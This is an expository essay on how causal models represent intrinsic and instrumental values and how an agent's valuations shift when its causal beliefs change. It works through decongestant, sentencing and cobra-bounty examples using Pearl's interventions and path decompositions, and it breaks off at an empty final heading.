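# Intrinsic and instrumental values in causal models, and how changed causal beliefs change what an agent values

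## What are intrinsic and instrumental values, and what is a causal model?

Philosophers distinguish between intrinsic value, which a thing has for its own sake, and instrumental value, which it has because of what it causes. An agent is a person, an organisation or anything else that chooses actions based on its goals. What an agent values instrumentally depends on its beliefs about cause and effect, so its instrumental values can change when those beliefs change, even if its intrinsic values stay the same. Causal models, developed in statistics and related sciences, offer a way to write down this dependence and calculate with it.

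Cold remedies are an example. In the mid-2000s, US lawmakers required pharmacies to keep pseudoephedrine, the decongestant in Sudafed, behind the counter because people could make methamphetamine from it. Manufacturers filled the open shelves with tablets that contained phenylephrine instead. Randy Hatton, a pharmacist who ran a drug-information hotline in Florida, recalls in Undark's *A Decongestant Debate That Won't Clear Up* (2026) that customers came back to complain that the new tablets didn't work. The US Food and Drug Administration (FDA) later reviewed the data, concluded that phenylephrine taken by mouth does not relieve a blocked nose, and proposed to end its use for that purpose. According to The Daily Record's *Drugmakers, retailers must face 'maximum strength' claim in decongestant false ad litigation* (2026), the proposal came in November 2024, a year after an advisory panel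 had reached the same conclusion and set off about 100 lawsuits.

Suppose a woman reads in the news that the FDA considers oral phenylephrine ineffective as a decongestant, and she throws her tablets away. She wants a clear nose as much as before, so she tries one of the alternatives in the FDA's *Key Information about Nonprescription, Over-the-Counter (OTC), Oral Phenylephrine*, such as a steroid spray or saline drops. She would have no use for those if she had stopped caring about her nose. The tablets haven't changed either, since they were just as useless when she bought them if the FDA is right. Only her belief about what the tablets do has changed, and that belief is fairly narrow. The FDA's proposal doesn't cover phenylephrine nasal sprays, so she may keep her spray, and a combination tablet that also contains acetaminophen will still treat her headache. According to Undark, the manufacturers'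 trade association maintains that the evidence supports the drug. A neighbour who trusts the association will go on buying the tablets, though he and the woman may want exactly the same thing.

*Intrinsic value* is the value something has for an agent for its own sake. Suppose that breathing comfortably has intrinsic value for the woman. *Instrumental value* is the value something has for an agent only because of what it causes. The tablets only ever had instrumental value for her. An agent's *ends* are its ultimate goals. In a model, they are the variables in the agent's utility function (a rule that gives each outcome a number according to how much the agent wants it) and the weights on those variables. A *valuation* is the overall value an agent places on something, given its ends and its present causal beliefs. The woman's valuation of the tablets fell to zero, but her ends did not change.

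Many writers say "terminal" where others say "intrinsic", as the EA Forum's *Intrinsic vs. instrumental value* notes. A short entry on the discussion site LessWrong describes reality as a web of causes and effects, in which an event's terminal value can be judged from that event alone, while its instrumental value depends on what it leads to. Instrumental values therefore shouldn't be summed across the web. Someone who wants a bar of chocolate also wants the car keys and the drive to the shop, but adding up the value of all three would count the same good three times.

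### Yudkowsky's decision system

In *Terminal Values and Instrumental Values*, the AI researcher Eliezer Yudkowsky (2007) points out that English uses one verb, "want", for both kinds of value. A man whose sister is ill wants her to live, and he also wants to give her penicillin. He wants to give her the penicillin because he expects it to cure her pneumonia. If he expected it to kill her, he would fight just as hard to keep it away from her. His wish that she live does not seem to depend on any further result.

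Yudkowsky himself raises a problem with that first definition. If saving the sister would cause a black hole to swallow the Earth, the brother would, in grief, withhold the penicillin. His wish to save her therefore depends on the consequences, so by that definition her life has only instrumental value for him. This is implausible, because he does not want his sister alive as a means to preventing a black hole.

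Yudkowsky's remedy is to drop English for a small formal system in which the two values are different types of object, as whole numbers and decimals are different types in some programming languages. The system has four parts:

- a list of outcomes: the sister lives, the sister dies;
- a list of actions: give penicillin, do not give it;
- a utility function from outcomes to numbers: 1 if she lives, 0 if she dies;
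- a conditional probability function, which gives the probability of each outcome for each action: with penicillin she lives with probability 0.9, without it with probability 0.3.

The *expected utility* of an action is the sum, over all outcomes, of the outcome's utility times its probability given the action:

EU(action) = Σ U(outcome) × P(outcome | action)

Giving penicillin therefore scores 1 × 0.9 + 0 × 0.1 = 0.9, and withholding it scores 1 × 0.3 + 0 × 0.7 = 0.3. The system picks the action with the higher score.

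Outcomes have utilities and actions have expected utilities. Both are numbers, but they measure different things, as wind speed and temperature do. Yudkowsky uses this distinction against a familiar argument that everyone is selfish. In his example, a philosopher claims that a mother cares only about her own states of mind. The mother then dies pushing her son out of the path of a truck. She can hardly have done this for her future happiness, so the philosopher answers that she must have attached importance to the decision. But the importance of a decision is an expected utility, which scores an action, while the original claim was about which outcomes the mother prefers. Yudkowsky's objection rules out only this defense of the selfishness claim. It does not prove that people are unselfish, since that depends on what their utility functions contain.

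The black hole is no longer a problem, because "Sister recovers, Earth destroyed" is a single outcome with a dreadful utility, though the sister's recovery can still count in its favour. But the system no longer contains instrumental values, because actions lead straight to complete outcomes with nothing in between. Yudkowsky says that restoring them requires representing the network of events through which an action works. If some state B regularly leads to a state C that the agent wants, the agent can plan by looking for ways to reach B, and B then has instrumental value. He regards this as a way to simplify calculation, which the planner should drop wherever the regularity fails. For example, a driver who needs to get into his car does not rip off the door with a steam shovel. Because instrumental values depend on the network the agent believes in, a change in factual belief changes them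 while the utility function stays fixed. A brother who came to think that penicillin causes pneumonia would stop wanting to give it to his sister.

This describes an ideal decision-maker, and Yudkowsky does not claim that people work this way. He says the human brain barely distinguishes means from ends, so a person who wants to ban guns to reduce crime may need a moment to see that reducing crime is itself a means to human lives and happiness. The formalism defines the distinction clearly, but in an actual person it is much messier, and whoever builds the model can get it wrong.

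### Two distinctions in goodness

"Intrinsic" can describe either where a thing's value comes from or how people value it. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Intrinsic vs. Extrinsic Value* gives "in itself" and "for its own sake" side by side as ways of expressing intrinsic value, but the philosopher Christine Korsgaard argued that these are different ideas. In *Two Distinctions in Goodness* (1983), she separates the source of a thing's value, which is either the thing itself (intrinsic) or something else (extrinsic), from how people value it, as an end (final) or as a means (instrumental). People can therefore value something as an end even when its value comes from another source. Kant held that people want happiness for its own sake but that happiness is good only when a good will accompanies it, which would make happiness a final good with an extrinsic source. Rabinowicz and Rønnow-Rasmussen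 also defend the view that some final values are not intrinsic in *A Distinction in Value* (1999). In Korsgaard's vocabulary, the values in a utility function are final values. Here, "intrinsic" means only that the agent values the thing for its own sake, regardless of where its value comes from.

Korsgaard's scheme still leaves "instrumental" a little imprecise. Langton (2007), in *Objective and Unconditioned Value*, reserves the word for what people value for the sake of its *effects*, which is also the sense that a causal model needs. A man may value his wedding ring for the sake of his marriage, for example, but not for anything the ring does. Langton would call the ring's value extrinsic but not instrumental. If the ring's worth to him does not lie in its effects, the modeller has to enter the ring in the utility function directly, perhaps with a condition about the marriage, and so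 has to class it as intrinsic. This mismatch rarely matters much for policies and medicines, but it might for heirlooms.

Langton also observes that penicillin had instrumental value for millennia before anyone discovered its powers. In that sense, a thing's instrumental value depends on its actual effects, while people value it according to the effects they believe it has. People can therefore fail to value something useful, as with penicillin before its discovery, or value something that isn't useful, as many did with phenylephrine tablets that, according to the FDA, were ineffective.

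### Graphs, equations and interventions

A causal model supplies Yudkowsky's missing network of events. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Causal Models* traces such models to the statistics of the 1920s, especially to the biologist Sewall Wright, and names the computer scientist Judea Pearl among the main recent influences. Wang, Richardson and Robins (2025) describe the aim in *Causal Inference* as "understanding the consequences of interventions". *Intervention*, a textbook chapter on decision-making, has examples small enough to follow by hand.

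A *causal graph* is a set of variables with arrows that run from cause to effect and never form a loop. If studying leads to passing a test, and passing leads to a prize, the graph is:

BEHAVIOUR → TEST → PRIZE

A *structural equation* is a rule that fixes a variable's value from the values of its direct causes. If 1 stands for studying, passing and winning, and 0 for their opposites, two equations describe the example, TEST := BEHAVIOUR and PRIZE := TEST. The sign ":=" means that the left side depends on the right but not the reverse, so handing someone the prize will not make them pass the test.

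An *intervention*, written do(X=x), sets a variable from outside, cutting the arrows into it and leaving the other mechanisms as they were. Under do(TEST=1), where a bribed examiner passes everyone, passing still leads to the prize, but studying no longer makes any difference. The student need not be able to intervene herself. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Causation and Manipulability*, an intervention is a causal process that comes from outside the system in the right way and has no essential connection with human action. This is useful for studying values because we can ask what an agent would gain from a change in a variable it can't change.

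The cutting of arrows matters most where two variables share a cause. In another example from *Intervention*, a potassium deficiency (D) gives a person spots in the vision (V) and also a craving that leads her to eat a banana (A). She gets a headache (H) when she has the spots and has not eaten a banana:

V := D  
A := D  
H := V × (1 − A)

The bananas prevent her headaches, but someone who only observed her might conclude that they do nothing, because without intervention she never gets a headache, whether or not she eats a banana. On deficient mornings she has the spots but eats the banana, and on other mornings she has no spots. If the shop has run out of bananas on a deficient morning, do(A=0) holds. This removes the arrow from D to A but leaves the one from D to V, so H = 1 × (1 − 0) = 1 and she gets a headache.

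We can compute expected utility in such a model by using the probabilities that hold under an intervention. Suppose, with invented numbers, that the deficiency occurs on one morning in five, a headache has utility −1, and nothing else matters to her. Going without bananas has an expected utility of 0.2 × (−1) + 0.8 × 0 = −0.2, while eating one every morning has an expected utility of 0.

Yudkowsky's formula used the plain conditional probability P(outcome | action). Someone who filled that in from the diary would score both choices at 0 and assign the bananas no value. He clearly intends the causal reading, since he describes the function as linking actions to their believed consequences, but his notation also allows the non-causal one. Decision theorists disagree about which reading a rational chooser should adopt in some peculiar cases. The best known is Newcomb's problem, where a reliable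 predictor has already filled a box or left it empty, based on its forecast of the choice the agent is about to make. But that dispute is about rational choice. The probabilities under do(X=x) are the right ones for working out what a thing is worth to an agent because of its effects, since without them we can't distinguish an effect from something that merely accompanies it.

An agent's valuations depend on the causal graph the agent believes, whether or not it is accurate. The woman with the cold once had an arrow in her graph from the tablet to her congestion, but she removed it. We can add her ends to the same graph as one more variable, called a utility node.

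A causal model can describe what an agent values, but it can't settle whether those values are correct. Langton mentions a miser who values money for its own sake and a child who loves a worthless teddy bear. A modeller would include the money in the miser's utility function and the bear in the child's without asking whether either should be valued. Or suppose two people favour harsh prison sentences, one because she expects them to reduce crime and the other because he wants offenders to suffer, even if crime stays the same. Both can be modelled perfectly well. Her belief about crime may be false, and evidence can count against it, as it did against the belief that phenylephrine works. Hatton obtained 11 of the 14 studies behind the drug's original approval, and Undark reports that only four of them showed an effect at the 10-milligram dose. No study of prisons could show in this way that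 the man is wrong to want offenders to suffer, because showing that would take a moral argument.

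## How are values written into a causal graph?

One causal graph can represent both supporters of harsh sentences and include their ends. A modeller usually builds such a graph by hand, although the philosopher Olav Vassend has proposed an automatic procedure. The examples from here on use harsh sentences and invented numbers.

The modeller begins by listing variables: what the agent is choosing, what the agent cares about, and whatever connects the two. Four are enough here, and each takes the value 1 (yes) or 0 (no):

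- P: the courts impose harsh sentences
- D: the threat of prison deters would-be offenders
- V: there are fewer victims
- S: prisoners endure the extra suffering that harsh sentences bring

The next step is to add the causal arrows and a rule for each variable that has arrows into it. Harsh sentences affect deterrence, and deterrence affects the number of victims, so P → D → V. D is a *mediator*, a variable on a causal path between a cause and an effect. The chance of deterrence is 0.875 with harsh sentences and 0.25 without them, since ordinary sentences also deter some people. The chance of fewer victims is 0.9 with deterrence and 0.1 without it. Harsh sentences also cause suffering, P → S, with the structural equation S := P. A missing arrow also represents a causal belief. Because no arrow runs straight from P to V, harsh sentences in this model protect people only through deterrence.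 Someone who believes that they also protect people by keeping dangerous offenders off the streets for longer needs a different graph.

The modeller adds the agent's values to the graph with a *utility node*, U. This is a variable without effects whose value is the agent's utility, calculated from the variables with arrows into it. The modeller draws an arrow into U from every variable that the agent values for its own sake, and from no others. Both supporters care about victims and count prisoners' suffering as bad, so V and S have arrows into U. D has none, because the supporters care whether would-be offenders are deterred only if this spares somebody.

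The last step is to write the utility function:

U = 10V − 4S + wP

Here w is the intrinsic worth of punishment as desert, that is, of offenders getting what they deserve. For the deterrence supporter w = 0, which amounts to having no arrow from P to U. For the other supporter, a retributivist, w = 5. (He is milder than a man who simply wants offenders to suffer, since that man would put a positive weight on S.) The whole graph is:

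P → D → V → U  
P → S → U  
P → U (only if w is not 0)

The weights apply to particular changes. Weights of 10 and 4 mean that this reduction in victims matters two and a half times as much as this amount of suffering, not that victims matter two and a half times as much as prisoners. If S stood for the suffering of ten times as many prisoners, its weight would have to change.

For the retributivist, P has both kinds of value. It has intrinsic value through its own arrow to U, and instrumental value through V, which counts in its favour, and through S, which counts against it. His choices between harsh and ordinary sentences can't fully reveal this because S always equals P in the model, so −4S + 5P equals 1P. The difference would show only if something broke the link between S and P, such as a prison that held people just as long but treated them kindly. The retributivist would welcome that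 prison, whereas a man with 1P and no concern for suffering would be indifferent.

### Three notations

Decision analysts draw such graphs as influence diagrams. In *Influence Diagram Retrospective*, Howard and Matheson (2005) date the invention to the mid-1970s and recall that it replaced awkward work with decision trees. They wanted a description that computers could process and lay people could follow (*Influence Diagrams*, Howard and Matheson 2005). A reference appendix, also titled *Influence Diagrams*, dates that paper's first publication to 1980 and lists "no loops" and "one value measure" among the rules. The second rule means that everything the agent cares about has to be measured on a single scale.

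In *Understanding Agent Incentives using Causal Influence Diagrams*, Everitt, Ortega and colleagues (2019) sort the variables into decision, utility and chance nodes. In their example, a machine learning system recommends a calorie intake (the decision) to improve a user's fitness (the utility). The best intake depends on how active the user is, but the system has access only to a step count. Dotted arrows mark the information available at the time of choosing, so one runs from the step count to the decision.

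The arrows of an ordinary influence diagram need not be causal. In *Agent Incentives*, Everitt, Carey and colleagues (2021) therefore require the arrows to follow the causal structure of the environment, so that the diagram can show the effects of an intervention. In 2019, Everitt and colleagues let utility nodes have effects, because forbidding this makes some situations awkward to model, but the 2021 definition rules it out. The utility node in the prison example follows the later definition. If being well off has effects of its own, such as making a person kinder, the modeller can add a separate variable for the state that has those effects.

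Halpern, Piermont and Vierø (2026), in *Unintended Consequences*, instead make utility one more variable inside the structural equations, called UTIL. They use the story of a colonial governor in India who paid a bounty for dead cobras, after which people began to breed cobras for the money. Let B stand for the bounty, H for whether people hunt snakes, and N for the size of the snake population, from 0 to 2. The governor's utility is:

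UTIL = −2N − (B × H)

The governor expects hunting to remove the snakes, so he calculates that the bounty yields −1 and doing nothing yields −2. In fact the breeding raises N to 2, and the bounty yields −4 − 1 = −5. The same equation for UTIL produces all three figures, because the governor was wrong only about the snakes. Separate equations thus keep ends cleanly apart from causal beliefs. But UTIL is formally a variable like the others, so one can write do(UTIL=100), which sets utility to 100 regardless of its causes. Halpern and colleagues specify separately which actions the agent can take, and a modeller has to exclude this one.

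In *Value-Focused Thinking*, a column for oil and gas engineers, the decision analyst Ralph Keeney organizes objectives into two structures, using pipeline planning as an example. Following safety procedures is a means to sound construction, which is a means to fewer accidents, which is a means to saving lives and sparing the environment. Such chains form a means-ends network. Saving lives is a *fundamental objective*, meaning it matters in itself. Keeney arranges fundamental objectives in a separate hierarchy, where broad ones divide into narrower ones.

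A summary of his book of the same name, *Value-Focused Thinking*, illustrates why the separation is useful. People want fewer children to die in car accidents because they want fewer people to die in car accidents. The children's deaths are part of the total rather than a cause of it, so this "because" is not causal. Drawing it as a causal arrow would allow an intervention that changed the total without changing any of its parts, which makes no sense.

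Keeney's network contains less than a causal graph. It has no structural equations, and it includes only means that the decision-maker can realistically control, so it would omit most causes of crime. His fundamental objectives also depend on the decision at hand. In one of his examples, the US Environmental Protection Agency might aim to reduce emissions of carbon monoxide, its concentration in the air, people's exposure to it, or the harm to their health. Each of the first three is an end for a narrow decision and a means for a wider one. A ministry reviewing sentencing could likewise treat deterrence as fundamental without considering victims. That may be sensible for the review, but it would be a mistake in a graph of what a person values, because the arrow from D to U would remain even after the person stopped believing that deterrence protects anyone.

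### Double counting

The most common error in these graphs is drawing an arrow to the utility node from something valued only as a means. Suppose a modeller hears both supporters praise deterrence and adds D to their utility functions. Deterrence raises the chance of fewer victims from 0.1 to 0.9, so it is already worth 0.8 × 10 = 8 to each of them through V. If the modeller also adds a term 8D, the same protection is counted twice, for a total of 16. Harsh sentences then look better than they are by the supporters' own standards. Any other policy that works through deterrence gets the same bonus, while a policy that protects as many people by treating addicts does not.

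Keeney warns against this when he tells engineers to leave means objectives out of the final evaluation. *Identifying, prioritizing, and using multiple objectives* (Keeney, 2013) gives an example where it can be hard to tell whether an objective is only a means. An environmental agency wants to help bears in a remote area, and it considers scoring its options by cost, hectares of bear habitat and number of bears. Habitat is a means to more bears, so scoring both would count the bears twice. But if the agency also cares about the other animals and plants that live there, it can keep habitat in the evaluation, provided that habitat's weight covers only those other species. In a causal graph, it would be safer to add those species as a variable with its own arrow to U. Otherwise the weight on habitat depends on an unstated belief about how much wildlife a hectare supports, which could be false.

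Double counting can be deliberate. In *Methods to inform the development of concise objectives hierarchies*, Marttunen, Haag and colleagues list lack of overlap as one feature of a good set of objectives, but note that stakeholders like to add objectives that favour the option they already prefer. They also describe a "splitting bias", in which dividing one objective into several can change the weight people give it, although the information is the same. A campaigner for harsh sentences who lists "safer streets" beside "fewer victims" may benefit from both effects.

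### Testing for a mere means

One test is to ask why something matters, then ask the same about the answer. According to *Techniques for Generating/Eliciting a Hierarchy or Network of Objectives* (2018), Clemen and Reilly use the question "Why is that important?" to separate means from fundamental objectives. For example, deterrence is important because it leads to fewer victims. If a person can't name a further effect that makes having fewer victims important, only V gets the arrow. Clemen and Reilly also ask what more general objective something is an aspect of, which helps identify the part-and-whole relations in Keeney's hierarchy.

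The question works badly for things with both kinds of value. If an analyst asks the retributivist why harsh sentences matter, he may answer, truthfully, that they deter crime. An analyst who stops there will treat P as only a means and miss its intrinsic value of 5. The retributivist may instead answer that offenders deserve harsh sentences, which is a reason but not an effect. If the analyst presses him for an effect, he may invent one, such as public satisfaction, and the graph will contain a causal belief he never held.

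G. E. Moore's test in *Principia Ethica* (1903) avoids this trouble by removing the effects. To find out whether something has intrinsic value, Moore imagines it existing alone and asks whether it would still be good. Deterrence fails the test because there is nothing good about discouraging crime in a world without potential victims. The retributivist's belief that wrongdoers deserve punishment should survive, because the test removes the useful effects that had obscured it.

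But punishment can't exist entirely alone. Without an offence it is just mistreatment, and the retributivist would be right to say he sees no value in that. Imagination is also unreliable here, because someone who has always linked prisons with safety may still approve of them after trying to imagine the safety away.

An intervention offers a less drastic version of Moore's test. We change one variable, hold every other variable in the graph fixed, and ask whether the agent cares about the change. For P, suppose that V = 1 and S = 1 whatever the courts do, so that there are few victims and prisoners suffer equally either way, perhaps because short sentences mean overcrowded cells. Harsh sentences then have utility 10 − 4 + w and ordinary ones 10 − 4, so the difference is exactly w. For D the difference is 0. Unlike Moore's version, this test lets us include the offence in the situation being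 judged. However, the result depends on which variables the graph includes. If the retributivist also believes that harsh sentences comfort the families of victims, and the graph has no variable for their comfort, he will report a difference that the modeller mistakes for intrinsic value.

### Values that do not add up

Moore held that the value of a whole need not equal the sum of the values of its parts. Imagining each part in isolation would not reveal the value of such a whole, which he called an organic unity. In his view, a beautiful object that nobody sees has little value, and so does bare consciousness, but the conscious enjoyment of a beautiful object has a great deal. He thought punishment might work in the same way. Wickedness and pain are both bad, but wickedness together with deserved pain may be less bad than wickedness that goes unpunished.

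A utility function can represent organic unities by multiplying variables. Let G = 1 if the person the court sentences is guilty. The retributivist's term becomes 5PG, so punishment has value as desert only when it falls on the guilty. Guilt now needs an arrow into U, although nobody values guilt for its own sake. We therefore have to read the rule for drawing arrows slightly more broadly, so that a variable gets an arrow if changing it while holding the others fixed would change the agent's utility in at least one case.

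Comparing two gambles can show whether values combine by simple addition. In the first, a coin toss decides between a guilty man going to prison and an innocent man staying free. In the second, it decides between a guilty man staying free and an innocent man going to prison. Both gambles carry an even chance of guilt and an even chance of prison, so an additive utility function must score them equally. Leaving victims aside, the retributivist's function 5PG − 4S gives the first gamble ½ × (5 − 4) + ½ × 0 = 0.5 and the second ½ × 0 + ½ × (−4) = −2. Almost everyone would also prefer the first gamble, though they might not use the same numbers.

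Keeney is more suspicious of such interactions. According to the summary of his book, they generally indicate that the analyst has overlooked a fundamental objective or has used a means as one. The cobra bounty is an example. The governor's utility contained the product B × H only because he pays when there is both a bounty and a hunter to collect it, and a variable for money spent would remove the product. The same change would not work for punishment. An analyst could define a variable J, "justice done", as P × G and give it a weight of 5. But money spent is an effect of the bounty and the hunting, whereas justice done consists in guilt and punishment, so no intervention could change J while P and G stayed the same. The product therefore belongs in the utility function. The running example can omit it on the optimistic assumption that the courts sentence only the guilty.

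### Feelings that depend on desires

The most serious objection to modelling values this way concerns pleasant feelings, which are among the least controversial examples of things people value for their own sake. Kusser and Spohn (1992) argue in *The Utility of Pleasure is a Pain for Decision Theory* that decision theory can't handle these feelings when they arise in a certain way.

In the standard picture, the total utility of something is its intrinsic utility plus the utility it has because of its effects. Driving, for example, is fun but may kill the driver. If A has one relevant effect, B, then:

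total(A) = intrinsic(A) + total(B) × P(B | A) + total(not-B) × P(not-B | A)

The calculation runs backwards from effects to causes. It works only if the agent can settle P(B | A) before knowing how much A is worth to her. Kusser and Spohn point out that this relies on a hidden causal assumption that her desire for A affects B only through A. The assumption usually holds for events in the outside world, since wanting fewer victims protects nobody until someone acts on it.

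Feelings often violate it. Two men watch the same Super Bowl, and when the Broncos score, one exults and the other gets nervous, because they want different teams to win. A woman who was miserable about one pregnancy is happy about the next, because this time she wants a baby. In her case the causal structure is:

desire for A → action → A → feeling  
desire for A → feeling

The second line makes the calculation circular. The chance of the feeling now depends on how much she wants A, so calculating total(A) requires P(B | A and total(A) = x), which already includes total(A). Averaging over the possible values of x doesn't help, because she would have to start out uncertain about her own valuation, and the calculation would then give her an exact figure for it.

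Kusser and Spohn trace the point to Joseph Butler's criticism of hedonism in 1729. Butler argued that happiness consists in enjoying things a person already has particular desires for, so self-love without such desires would have nothing to pursue except the avoidance of pain. Asking people why something matters can therefore also mislead an analyst, who could conclude that pleasure is their only end because they will answer "because I enjoy it" about almost anything. Kusser and Spohn accept that answer as a good reason for wanting something, but they deny that the want is in general derived from a desire for joy. Often the person enjoys the thing partly because she wanted it.

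Their remedy is to look for a valuation that reproduces itself:

x = intrinsic(A) + total(B) × P(B | A and total(A) = x) + total(not-B) × P(not-B | A and total(A) = x)

Suppose, again with invented numbers, that a woman is thinking of joining a choir. She values singing only for the joy it may bring, and joy has utility 10 while its absence has 0. If her valuation of the choir, x, is 5 or more, the chance of joy is 0.9, and otherwise it is 0.1. Both x = 9 and x = 1 are solutions, because 10 × 0.9 = 9 and 10 × 0.1 = 1. If keenness made joy less likely, so that the two chances were swapped, there would be no solution, because a valuation of 9 would lead to 1 and a valuation of 1 would lead back to 9. Kusser and Spohn expect that continuity assumptions could exclude this last case. If the chance of joy changed gradually with x instead of jumping at 5, some valuation between 0 and 10 would equal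 the expected utility it led to.

If the equation has several solutions, the agent could adopt the highest. Kusser and Spohn doubt that anyone could deliberate this way, because people rarely know how satisfying an activity like free climbing would be if they wanted to do it, and they can't take up a desire at will. They instead offer the equation as a model of learning. When the thrill of rock 'n' roll fades, for example, a person's desires no longer fit her satisfactions and she has reason to change them, though she can't tell from the equation where to look for desires that fit better.

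This remedy works better as a check on consistency than as a method of calculation, and the objection it answers is sound. In the choir example, the woman could value the choir at 1 or at 9 with the same ends and causal beliefs, so ends and causal beliefs do not always determine what a thing is worth to an agent. The problem is limited, though, because a modeller can represent the strength of her present desire as a variable separate from U, with an arrow to her joy. The desire comes before the joy, so the graph has no loop, and anyone who knows how much she wants to sing can calculate what the choir is worth to her. The result may not match her desire. If she values the choir at 6, the calculation gives 9, and Kusser and Spohn are right that one of the two ought to change.

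The prison example avoids this problem because neither supporter's utility function contains the supporter's own feelings, and wanting prisoners to suffer less does not by itself help them. The problem would arise if a modeller decided that the retributivist really values the satisfaction of seeing offenders punished, and replaced the arrow from P to U with an arrow from that satisfaction to U. He is satisfied largely because he wants offenders to get what they deserve, and the new graph would not represent that desire.

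## How is the instrumental value of something calculated?

To find out what harsh sentences are worth to someone, we work out how much utility that person could expect if the courts imposed them, and subtract the utility to expect if the courts did not. In general, the valuation of X=x, compared with an alternative setting x′, is:

value(x rather than x′) = E[U | do(X=x)] − E[U | do(X=x′)]

E[U | do(X=x)] is the expected utility when an intervention sets X to x. The choice of alternative matters, because harsh sentences might be better than letting offenders go free but worse than ordinary sentences.

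In the running example, the chance of fewer victims is 0.875 × 0.9 + 0.125 × 0.1 = 0.8 under harsh sentences and 0.25 × 0.9 + 0.75 × 0.1 = 0.3 under ordinary ones. With S = P and U = 10V − 4S + wP, this gives:

E[U | do(P=1)] = 10 × 0.8 − 4 + w = 4 + w  
E[U | do(P=0)] = 10 × 0.3 = 3

Harsh sentences are therefore worth 1 + w, which is +1 to the deterrence supporter (w = 0) and +6 to the retributivist (w = 5). Only these differences are meaningful, because adding 100 to every utility would change the 4 and the 3 but not the +1.

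The same formula applies to things that nobody can choose directly, such as deterrence. Deterrence has a value of 8 for both supporters, as found earlier. They agree because do(D=1) changes neither the suffering nor the amount of deserved punishment.

### Splitting a value by its paths

The +1 and the +6 each combine several things, which we can separate by following the arrows from P to U:

- P → U carries w, the intrinsic value of punishment as desert.
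- P → D → V → U carries 5. Harsh sentences raise the chance of deterrence by 0.625, and deterrence is worth 8.
- P → S → U carries −4.

Computer scientist Judea Pearl worked out a general method for this. Pearl (2013), in *Direct and Indirect Effects*, imagines changing a cause along some paths while the other paths carry on as if nothing had happened. Write M₀ for the values that the mediators would take under ordinary sentences and M₁ for their values under harsh ones. Then:

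direct part = E[U(P=1, M₀)] − E[U(P=0, M₀)]  
indirect part = E[U(P=0, M₁)] − E[U(P=0, M₀)]

The direct part is (3 + w) − 3 = w, and the indirect part is (8 − 4) − 3 = 1. Only things valued for their own sake have arrows into U, so the direct part is the intrinsic value of harsh sentences and the indirect part is their instrumental value. This gives "direct" a more definite meaning than it has in most causal models, where a direct effect is one that the modeller hasn't broken down further.

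Splitting a value this way is useful when someone might remove one path and leave the rest. In Pearl's example, a drug company wants to remove a side effect, a headache, and needs to know whether the drug would still work. The equivalent for sentencing is the kindly run prison that the retributivist would welcome. If that prison deterred just as well, it would be worth 5 to the deterrence supporter and 10 to the retributivist.

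Different paths can also have opposite effects. Pearl gives the example of a contraceptive pill that is suspected of causing thrombosis but also prevents some cases by preventing pregnancy, which can itself cause thrombosis. The pill's total effect depends on how likely the women taking it were to become pregnant without it, while its direct biological effect should be much the same everywhere. Similarly, a total of +1 for harsh sentences could be the sum of two large effects that nearly cancel, and a small change in either could make the total negative.

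### When causes interact

The parts add up because none of them depends on another. Pearl shows that the direct and indirect parts sum to the total in linear models but not in general. He describes a patient who takes aspirin only if she receives a certain drug, and whom the drug helps only if she has taken aspirin. The drug cures her, because receiving it leads her to take the aspirin. But the direct part is 0, because she would stay ill if she got the drug without the aspirin. If aspirin alone does nothing for her disease, the indirect part is also 0, because she would stay ill if she got the aspirin without the drug.

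Pearl's general rule gets the right total by subtracting the direct part of the reverse change from the indirect part. For this patient, the direct part of the reverse change is the effect of taking the drug away while she keeps the aspirin. She would no longer be cured, so if a cure counts as 1, that effect is −1. The indirect part is 0, so the total is 0 − (−1) = 1.

People's values can also contain interactions. A sterner retributivist might think a comfortable prison gives nobody what they deserve. His term for desert is 5PS, not 5P, so punishment has value only if it hurts. Leaving victims aside, we can introduce the change in two steps. If P changes first, it adds 0, and the suffering then adds −4 + 5 = +1. If the suffering comes first, it adds −4, and P then adds +5. The total is +1 either way, but punishment's direct share is 0 in one order and 5 in the other. Neither order is more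 correct, so there is no unique answer to how much of the total is intrinsic.

One can always make the parts add up to the total by choosing an order and starting the second calculation where the first one stopped. *Counterfactual Graphical Models for Longitudinal Mediation Analysis with Unobserved Confounding* (2012) proves that, calculated this way, the effect along any chosen set of paths plus the effect along all the others equals the total. *Decomposition of the Total Effect for Two Mediators* (2020) instead gives interactions their own terms. For the sterner retributivist, that means 0 for punishment alone, −4 for suffering alone and +5 for their interaction. This seems the more honest way to report his values, since the 5 belongs to the combination.

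Counting the people harmed along each path causes a similar problem. *Path-specific harm decomposition* (2026) points out that a person can be worse off along one path but better off along another, and so not be harmed overall. Adding up the numbers of people harmed along each path therefore may not give the number the policy harms. An agent who cares about how many people end up worse off has to look at the final outcomes.

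### Values along a single path

Values on separate paths can be added if they don't interact, but values at successive points on the same path can't, as with the chocolate bar and the car keys. Suppose a campaigner lists three benefits of harsh sentences: they protect people (worth 5), increase deterrence (0.625 × 8 = 5) and reduce the number of victims (0.5 × 10 = 5). Each figure is correct, but all three measure the same expected reduction in victims, so their sum of 15 is three times the correct value.

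For a path like this one, we multiply the change in deterrence (0.625) by its effect on the chance of fewer victims (0.8) and by the weight on victims (10), which gives 5.

The same mistake can occur when somebody combines two measures. To the deterrence supporter, harsh sentences are worth +1 and deterrence is worth 8, but a package of harsh sentences and guaranteed deterrence is worth 4, not 9, because harsh sentences add only suffering once something else guarantees deterrence. The package yields 10 × 0.9 − 4 = 5, while ordinary sentences with no deterrence yield 10 × 0.1 = 1.

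### Correlation and the confounded districts

Observed frequencies can hide a real effect, as in the banana example. They can also make it look as if there is an effect when there is none, as in this variant of the prison example. Suppose harsh sentences have no effect on the number of victims. Half the districts are rich and half are poor, and 80% of the rich districts and 20% of the poor ones sentence harshly. The chance of fewer victims is 0.9 in rich districts and 0.1 in poor ones, whether or not they sentence harshly.

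Of the harsh districts, 80% are rich, compared with 20% of the others. Harsh districts therefore have fewer victims in 0.8 × 0.9 + 0.2 × 0.1 = 74% of cases, and the others in only 0.2 × 0.9 + 0.8 × 0.1 = 26%. Someone who looks only at the sentencing records and the crime figures would infer from this gap of 0.48 that harsh sentences are worth 10 × 0.48 − 4 = +0.8 to the deterrence supporter. But harsh sentences bring suffering and protect nobody. The chance of fewer victims is 0.5 under either intervention, so harsh sentences yield 5 − 4 = 1 and ordinary ones yield 5, which gives harsh sentences a causal value of −4.

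The +0.8 correctly measures the value of learning that a district sentences harshly, not the value of making it do so. A person who learns this about her district has some reason to be pleased, since the district is probably rich. Shachter and Heckerman make the same point about income tax in *Pearl Causality and the Value of Control*. You would welcome being free to pay no tax, but learning that you will pay none is more worrying, because you may have lost your job.

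### Causal and evidential valuation

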